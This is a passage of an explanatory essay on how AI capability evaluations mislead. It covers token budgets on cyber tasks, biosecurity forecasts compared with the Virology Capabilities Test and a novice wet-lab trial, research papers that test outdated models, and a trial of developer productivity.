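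A higher token limit also makes AI seem to improve faster. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best models' horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI had already warned that its estimates at 2.5 million tokens were too low.

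A fixed token limit hides what models can do on the longest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. According to AISI, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model made new progress by using up to a billion tokens.

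Outside hacking, the results are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points the models' average score rose when they could use more tokens than published tests typically allow.

| Benchmark | Typical limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
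| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks gained little partly because their usual token limits were already high. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit is raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual limit was very low, but extra tokens still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, and the gain amounts to between one and two of them.

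These gains also depend on generous scoring. A model could submit up to 999 answers to each question, and the run counted as a success if any was right. In half the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

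This generous scoring is realistic for tasks where success is easy to recognise. Someone trying to break into a computer, for example, finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. But a person asking an obscure question about history has no answer key, so a correct reply among a dozen wrong ones is of little use.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. Running several attempts in parallel helped less than it could have, because the models often produced a correct solution but failed to choose it. By contrast, on one family of questions in *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgments about scientific ideas, accuracy rose from near zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools to search a fixed collection of evidence.

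Scaffolds still matter, though less than in 2024. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that changing the scaffold could move SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. METR compared its own standard scaffold with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no clear advantage for the commercial ones. AISI notes that METR's results suggest very large token budgets may not help on all software tasks. On many programming tasks, a good general scaffold now seems to achieve most of what a specialised one would, which was not true when GPT-4 Turbo had to answer in a single JSON field.

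McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A budget that barely limited a model from early 2025 may therefore hide a good deal of what its successor can do.

### Older models and the flaws credited to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, showed existing public models, several of them small and cheap, code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models recognised the most prominent flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model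 itself.

The result shows that the older models could recognise the flaw when given the right piece of code. But AISLE knew which piece to give them because Mythos had already found the flaw. Choosing the code did part of the task for the models, because much of security research, as Glazunov and Brand wrote two years earlier, consists of finding the right places to look.

AISLE could answer that a scaffold can select the code by splitting a whole program into pieces and showing each one to a cheap model. That would work only if the model rarely raised false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed, and a model always flags the flawed one but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It would raise about 2,000 false alarms while finding one real flaw. A test on flawed code alone can't distinguish this model from one that rarely flags sound code.

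A scaffold like Naptime can filter out false alarms by having the model try to trigger each suspected flaw and keeping only those that make the program crash. An older model would then need to write a working test as well as recognise the flaw, which is harder than recognising it alone. A fair comparison would give Mythos and the older models the same complete program, tools and budget, without telling any of them where to look.

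## 2024–2026: Biosecurity experts' estimates against test results

AISLE's older models could recognise a flaw when given the relevant section of code, which is easier than finding it in a whole program. Biology has a similar gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work. In one survey, experts greatly underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test. In another survey a few months later, most respondents overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

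### The survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

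The institute asked the experts how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then gave them thirteen scenarios, each with AI reaching a particular ability by early 2026, and asked how each would change their answer and when they expected AI to reach that ability. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030.

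The institute, working with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched the best team. The institute also thinks AI had probably gained a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

### How the test works

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the VCT was built. Virologists with at least one year of graduate research, and nearly six on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The researchers then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and excluded material they judged too hazardous. The final test has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

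The researchers gave virologists questions matched to their declared specialities. According to Epoch AI, the virologists could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because those scores come from different sets of questions, a fairer comparison uses only the questions each virologist answered, and on those o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

The specialists' score of 22.1% looks strangely low, and the form of the questions may be one reason. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes them as asking which factors in a scenario matter and which don't. Suppose a question lists five factors and gives credit only if all five are judged correctly. Someone who judges each factor correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would score 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Raising that to 85% would double the score to about 44%. Under this kind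 of marking, a moderate advantage in knowledge can produce a very large difference in scores.

The images don't seem to explain the low score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, gives an expert score of 21.1% on just the text questions from a later, 279-question version of the test.

SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts are worse at finding this consensus than its researchers had expected. A model trained on the whole field's writing may be better at it. SecureBio also found a few questions where AI models consistently disagreed with the key, so some of the answers marked wrong may be correct.

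### What the experts could have known

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) compares several models with individual virologists. The first four models in the table came out before the survey or as it began.

| Model | Release | Virologists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 75% |
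| o1 | December 2024 | 89% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 95% |

SecureBio reports that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test. So AI had overtaken the typical specialist before the institute sent out its first question. Nobody had published these results, but the respondents could have tried the models on problems from their own work.

The institute's question used a higher standard, however, because a team can pool its members' knowledge and the best of five teams should outscore most individuals. So o1's lead over 89% of individuals doesn't show that it would have matched that team. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until two months after the survey ended. The prediction therefore resembles Lee Sedol's about AlphaGo, in that the system that proved it wrong may have existed when the respondents answered, but they had no chance to test it.

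The experts also did not know what the best team of virologists would score. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers decided to measure this after seeing how much the scenario raised the experts' risk estimates. An expert who knew exactly how good o1 was could still have answered "after 2030" if they expected the best team to score 80%. Some of the error may therefore have come from overestimating virologists.

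Even so, it is hard to explain the whole error that way. If the respondents had known that a model already on sale beat nine in ten specialists, few would have expected models to take five more years to match the best team. Most of them had probably misjudged what existing models could do, as well as how much models would improve over the next few months. SecureBio found a possible explanation when it asked some of the virologists who had worked on its test whether they used language models in their research. All of them said no, although almost all thought a model that matched them on the test would make them much more productive.

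### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The same experts thought that AI passing this test would be dangerous. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best team. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The survey only loosely supports TIME's headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", though that is a natural reading. Respondents who expected the result after 2030 had to imagine a world where AI achieved it by early 2026. They may have raised their estimates because they assumed that AI in such a world was progressing faster in every way. When the test result arrived early, they could have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought, rather than that the world was more dangerous.

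Another pair of answers suggests that the figures are rough. The experts estimated that the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That is slightly below their figure for AI matching virologists on a test, although giving millions of people that practical ability would surely be more dangerous. The experts also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. They estimated that the risk in the influenza scenario would fall to 0.4% if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

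### A review that saw no immediate risk

In December 2024, as the survey was starting, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of research on two possible dangers: that language models would give people dangerous information and help them plan, and that specialised biological software would help design new pathogens or toxins. They found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. Their January 2025 revision kept this conclusion, calling biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

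The VCT results don't refute this, because Peppin and colleagues were writing about harm in the world and never claimed that a model couldn't answer virologists' questions. They also acknowledged that few studies had looked at help with laboratory troubleshooting, which is the skill the VCT measures and the one where the models were strongest. Their review could therefore show only that nobody had demonstrated a danger.

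Their advice that researchers concentrate on AI built for biology, rather than on all general-purpose models, turned out to be poor, because the models that beat the virologists were general-purpose. Their other main recommendation, which was good, was to study the whole process of causing harm, including materials, facilities and practical skills.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* took the opposite view of models from the same period, arguing that safety assessments relied too heavily on the importance of tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. RAND's researchers questioned three models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, and reported that the models gave accurate instructions. They also cited a Norwegian extremist who had carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. That case shows that an amateur can manage difficult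 technical work, but measuring how often amateurs succeed and how much AI would improve their chances required a trial with real beginners.

### The laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the developers' safety filters off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

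Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference of one person is too small to suggest that AI hindered participants, but there was also no sign of the large benefit that many people had feared.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. On the first core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, but this comparison is less reliable because people who drop out may differ between the groups.

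The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps and compared the share of each group that reached each one. The AI group had the larger share at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a participant who gets past an early step has a better chance of reaching all the later ones. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial doesn't rule out either.

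A benefit of this size could easily go undetected in the main result. The AI group's success rate on the cell task was about 1.25 times that of the internet group. If that advantage had lasted to the end, it would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 8.3%, or roughly one extra person out of 77.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people finished that the trial was much less sensitive than they had intended. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and if AI had tripled the odds, a 73% chance.

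The completion rate doesn't measure how many participants could have made a virus from start to finish, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject outside the sessions, and a determined attacker might have more time and better software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

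### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the actual results.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
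| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to measure a moderate benefit from AI, but it was large enough to show that the overall forecast for the AI group was too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, as forecast, about 21 of the 77 people should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly wrong. If the true rate had been 12%, as forecast, about nine people should have finished, and the chance of five or fewer finishing would have been about one in ten.

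The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, mainly because they expected too much of the beginners. Their median figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the benefit that Hong and colleagues later estimated. The superforecasters' figures imply a doubling. This comparison is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, and a ratio of medians doesn't show what any individual believed. Still, it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was underestimating how hard their work is for beginners.

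Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

By the time of this survey, SecureBio had published o3's test result, which the experts in the earlier survey had associated with a risk of 1.5%. Yet the new group's median starting estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier group's estimate without that result. The groups and the exact questions differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, the figures show no sign of anything close to the fivefold increase implied by the earlier group's estimates.

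### How both errors can be true

The first survey was about how well a model answers an expert's question that includes the relevant details, while the second was about whether a beginner with a model can finish weeks of practical work. Beginners have to notice when something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. A better model helps most with the advice, so someone who can't describe the problem or do the work may gain little from it.

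The trial gives this explanation some support. Hong and colleagues found that the models could give participants clear step-by-step guidance for growing cells but often gave wrong answers on a more technical task. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much of the VCT consists of questions about images. Heavier users of AI did no better on the cell task than lighter users, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

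People without AI also came to overrate it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them, while those using AI became less confident that it did. This may be what happened to the forecasters, who knew the models had impressive test scores but had not watched beginners try to use them.

The institute does not report how many people took part in both surveys, so the results don't show whether the same people made both mistakes. The second group may have been correcting for the first group's error. By the time of the second survey, o3's score was public and AI companies were warning that their models might soon help beginners make weapons, so forecasters who had underestimated AI had good reason to raise their estimates.

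Ho and Berg (2025) had described the underlying problem before the trial began, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They argued that a low score on a biology test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because tests leave out so much of the real work. This is consistent with the rule that a success is stronger evidence about a model than a failure is, because that rule concerns whether the model can do the task in the test. A high score on the VCT shows that o3 can answer virologists' questions, but not whether a beginner can use the answers. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

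One way to avoid this problem is to define the danger by what people achieve. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much AI might raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. In its main scenario, that chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, but only if randomised trials show that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza, and AI also helps people produce workable attack plans. Active Site's trial, which Righetti helped to lead, found no such increase, although its participants were mostly undergraduates and its tasks were easier.

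### Later trials

Trials of written and computer-based work have found larger benefits. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with AI. On average, they were about four times as accurate as people without it. But as in the 2024 diagnosis trial, the models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give.

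Before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic tested more experienced people, giving 33 doctoral-level biologists a written exercise. Those using AI averaged 0.64, and those using only the internet averaged 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. Experts can judge a model's advice better than beginners can, so they may gain practical help from it sooner. But this exercise, like the one by SecureBio and Scale AI, tested what people could write or work out at a computer, so it can't show whether they would have succeeded in a laboratory.

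The 2025 trial is also a poor guide to today's models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. After seeing the results, the institute's forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their predictions for 2026 ranged from 6% to 7.5%. But four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true 2025 rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so the forecasters agreed more closely on the 2026 rate than the evidence justified even for 2025.

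## 2022–2026: Research papers that test outdated models

A study can be right about the model it tested and still mislead readers about what AI can do. Better models were available by the time the results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out, but Hong and colleagues named the models they tested and dated the trial, so a careful reader can allow for the delay. Many papers omit these details, and about half of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. Negative conclusions of this kind also cover better models that the researchers never tested.

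### How one model becomes "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a medical paper that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. With dates added, the paper's history might look like this:

- February 2025: A hospital team decides to test whether AI can diagnose patients from written case descriptions. It chooses GPT-4o mini, although OpenAI already sells o1, a stronger model that reasons before answering.
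- March 2025: The team asks about each case once, without solved examples, web search or other tools. The model gets most of the cases wrong.
- 15 April 2025: The team submits its paper. The methods section names GPT-4o mini but leaves out the exact version, the test dates and the settings. OpenAI releases o3 the next day.
- 21 October 2025: A journal publishes the paper after 189 days, a typical delay in medicine. The abstract states that large language models fail at clinical diagnosis. OpenAI has been selling GPT-5 since August.
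- 25 October 2025: A newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".
- June 2026: A hospital guideline cites the paper as evidence about AI. The test is now 15 months old.

The team may have reported its test accurately, and the newspaper and the hospital only repeated what they had read. But as the result spread, people stopped mentioning that the team had tested GPT-4o mini, asking it once and without tools. By October the headline applied the result to GPT-5, which nobody in the story had tested. Even GPT-4o mini might have done better with another prompt.

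Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) reports that an Oxford University study found AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, while ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. The Oxford team had named the models it tested, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite as good practice, but summaries of the study replaced the three names with "AI".

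Some papers describe older models as recent. *Information Extraction of Doctoral Theses Using Two Different Large Language Models*, which appeared on 10 December 2025, calls GPT-4o "recent", although OpenAI had released it 19 months earlier.

A paper can name its model without identifying the version tested. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticised a review that had pooled studies of language models in mental health care, pointing out that OpenAI had sold several versions of GPT-4 under one name. On a test of recognising prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version. The reviewers, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), agreed in *Authors’ Reply* that versions differ but said that treatments in health research are rarely identical across studies either.

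### How far behind the tested models were

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote *Frontier Lag* to measure how common these problems are. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched their keywords. A language model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. The researchers coded a sample by hand to check the language model's results.

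Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Its makers estimate benchmark difficulty and model ability together, and set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points.

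The table compares this gap with the differences between some well-known models. The scores for o1 and o3 come from Epoch AI, and the other figures from Gringras and Salahshoor.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | o3 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 |
| Best model in the median paper | Best model available | 10.45 |
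| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | 12.6 |

The median paper was 10.45 points behind, a little less than the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

The gap also grew by about 4 points a year. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year, while the scores of the models tested in papers rose about two-thirds as fast. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The gap probably narrowed in 2024 because GPT-4, the model that papers tested most that year, stayed close to the best for a long time.

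### The effect of missing dates and names

These figures vary widely depending on when researchers are assumed to have run their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in points |
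|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, less than the difference between o1 and o3. One possible reason is that researchers usually finish their tests much more than 180 days before publication. If the typical delay is a year, the median for all papers is 3.83, close to the figure for dated papers. In that case, most researchers chose a fairly good model, which fell behind while they wrote up their results and waited for publication. Another possibility is that researchers who record their test dates also choose models more carefully. The study can't separate these explanations, so the 10.45-point gap is weak evidence that researchers chose poor models at the time.

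But the gap on the day of publication matters more to readers. The first row of the table approximates it by comparing nearly every paper's model with the best one on sale when the paper appeared. The gap in that row is almost 15 points and hardly depends on guesses about test dates.

The estimate depends on a guess about which model the researchers used. Many papers mention only "ChatGPT", and Gringras and Salahshoor counted these as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found 189 such papers whose full text named the model. In 119 of them the real model was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in the other 70 the gap was the same. Counting "ChatGPT" instead as the best model available in ChatGPT at the time, including to paying users, lowers the overall median (with the 180-day assumption) from 10.45 to 2.21. That choice is probably too generous, because many papers turned out to have used older models. Varying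 the assumed model with the date of the test gives a median of 9.01.

Journal articles had a median gap of 12.63 points, compared with 2.91 for preprints, which authors post online without waiting for review. The 180-day assumption probably makes the gap for preprints look smaller than it was, since they tend to appear sooner after the tests. The evidence that the gap grew is stronger than the evidence for its size, because the gap grew under every assumption about dates.

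### Broad conclusions and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a class. In their hand-coded sample, the share was 42.4% for papers published up to 2024 and 59.9% for later ones. A broad conclusion can be reasonable if a paper tested many of the best models, but their count doesn't separate such papers from those that tested a single weak model.

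Readers also rarely learn how researchers set up the model. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts stated whether the model had access to them. When a model fails, the reader therefore can't tell whether the researchers had switched off something it needed.

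In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers had three problems at once. They tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, used a bare set-up or did not describe their set-up, and drew conclusions about AI in general without comparing the model with people.

Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. As an illustration, Gringras and Salahshoor suppose that nine features of a test, such as the choice of model, reasoning, tools and scaffold, each hold performance to 90% of what it could be. If the effects are independent, the share that remains is

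0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

A system that could solve 80% of a set of tasks would then solve only about 31%. If each feature instead cut performance to 95% of its previous level, the system would keep about 63% of its original performance.

The paper also works through an example on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, going from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored down to 9.9% for an older model with a poor set-up. The result is rough because six of the nine steps are estimates based on other results, and the three steps measured directly changed the model as well as the setting.

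The paper warns that settings interact and can compensate for one another, so multiplying their separate effects may overestimate or underestimate the combined loss. Suppose a model loses 10% of the tasks when its tools are removed, and also 10% when its reasoning is turned off. If these are the same tasks, doing both leaves 90%, whereas multiplication gives 81%. But suppose the model can solve another 20% of the tasks with either tools or reasoning. It loses none of these when one is removed and all of them when both are, and multiplying the separate effects would miss this loss completely.

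### Whether old models lead to wrong conclusions

A paper can test a model far behind the best and still reach the right conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how often a better model would have succeeded where the tested one failed. Their index measures general ability, which may be a poor guide to a particular skill such as diagnosis. Their two coders agreed on a paper's main model less often than the study's plan required, although other ways of choosing that model gave medians between 10.45 and 14.01.

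They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use models further behind the best than papers with positive ones. The data did not confirm this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and the 95% range included zero.

Testing an old model is a bigger problem for a paper that concludes AI can't do a task than for one that concludes it can. If GPT-3.5 could do a task in 2023, AI can still do it in 2026, but GPT-3.5's failures are very weak evidence about newer models.

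### Other measurements in medicine

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the age of the models studied instead of their ability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research. For the 5,775 records where they could, they calculated the time between the release of the newest model named in the paper and the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in spring 2026.

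Models get older even if researchers do nothing, so the team also calculated that the average delay would have reached about 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of models. Researchers had therefore moved to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the delay from growing.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, used some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of trials, because the difference disappeared among papers on model families that were still getting new versions. But their method makes this result almost inevitable. When a paper names GPT-4, they assume it used the latest version available at publication, so a two-year trial and a two-week test of GPT-4 published on the same day are assigned the same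 model age. A trial that began with a current model can also seem to have chosen poorly if the developer stops updating that model before the results come out. The length of trials may still explain much of the difference.

They also report that half of the randomised trials did not specify a model version, but they searched only titles and abstracts. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 papers in leading medical journals against a list of reporting requirements. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's summary, 96.9% reported the model version, but only 50.9% reported the test date, 49.1% the exact prompt and 6.3% whether the model had web access. The figure for dates is much higher than the 18.4% in *Frontier Lag*, probably because Ko and colleagues looked only at leading journals.

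In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) found that only 7 of 40 papers from 2025 and 2026 gave an identifier precise enough to determine the exact model tested. Iacono chose the papers for variety, so they don't represent the whole field. The newest model tested was a median of 395 days old in the journal articles and 56 days old in the preprints. But in three preprints from the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old, so quick publication doesn't guarantee a recent model.

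### Why researchers test older models

Researchers often have good reasons to use an older or cheaper model, since the best models can be expensive to test and a grant may not cover the cost. Gringras and Salahshoor switched models to read the 112,303 papers in their study, partly because the new one cost about 7% as much per token as the one they had planned to use. They want funders to pay for access, though they did not measure how much of the gap comes from cost.

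Even specialist testers can have trouble getting enough access to new models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share one connection to a new model and quickly reach its usage cap, so they can't run large tests before the model's release.

Researchers also test older models to make their results reproducible. If they change models halfway through a trial, they may not be able to tell which one produced the result. If they use an older model that anyone can download, others can repeat the test years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only online.

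Studying the systems people actually use is also useful. If most patients ask a free chatbot for advice, a health service learns more from testing that chatbot than from testing the best model with expert prompts. The Oxford study found that much of the trouble came from how people asked their questions, which a better model might not fix. Iacono argues that findings about people and institutions often stay relevant longer than rankings or claims about what AI can and can't do. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, defended slow, peer-reviewed research for a different reason. She told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies.

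These are good reasons to test GPT-4o mini, but they don't justify a conclusion about all language models. An abstract can name the tested model in a few words.

### Checklists and small reruns

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist. Its three core items are the exact model version, the range of AI systems that the paper's claim covers, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that most papers could meet these requirements in about two sentences. The test date is not a core item, which is odd given how much their own results depend on missing dates. A companion document treats the date as essential, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two versions. For medical research, Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) developed REFINE, an international checklist for studies of language models, which they present in *Reporting checklist for foundation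 and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*.

Even if a paper describes its test completely, readers still can't tell what a better model would have done. Iacono thinks repeating a whole study after every release would be expensive and often unnecessary. Instead, authors could list the important new models when a journal accepts their paper. If the main conclusion might change, they could rerun a small set of questions they had chosen in advance. Only 3 of Iacono's 40 papers had clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model.

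The hypothetical hospital team could have tested GPT-5 on fifty of its hardest cases in September 2025, a month before publication. If GPT-5 had solved most of them, the team would have had to limit its conclusion to GPT-4o mini.

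## Overestimates, and whether the errors lean one way

Experts have also overestimated existing systems. Forecasters expected AI to help the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial more than it did, and Perez and colleagues found that researchers had overstated what GPT-3 could do for someone with only a few solved examples. In another trial, experienced programmers overestimated AI tools they were using themselves.

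### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) of METR describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers chose 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

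The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 outside economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a cut of about 39% and the specialists about 38%, so both groups were further off than the programmers.

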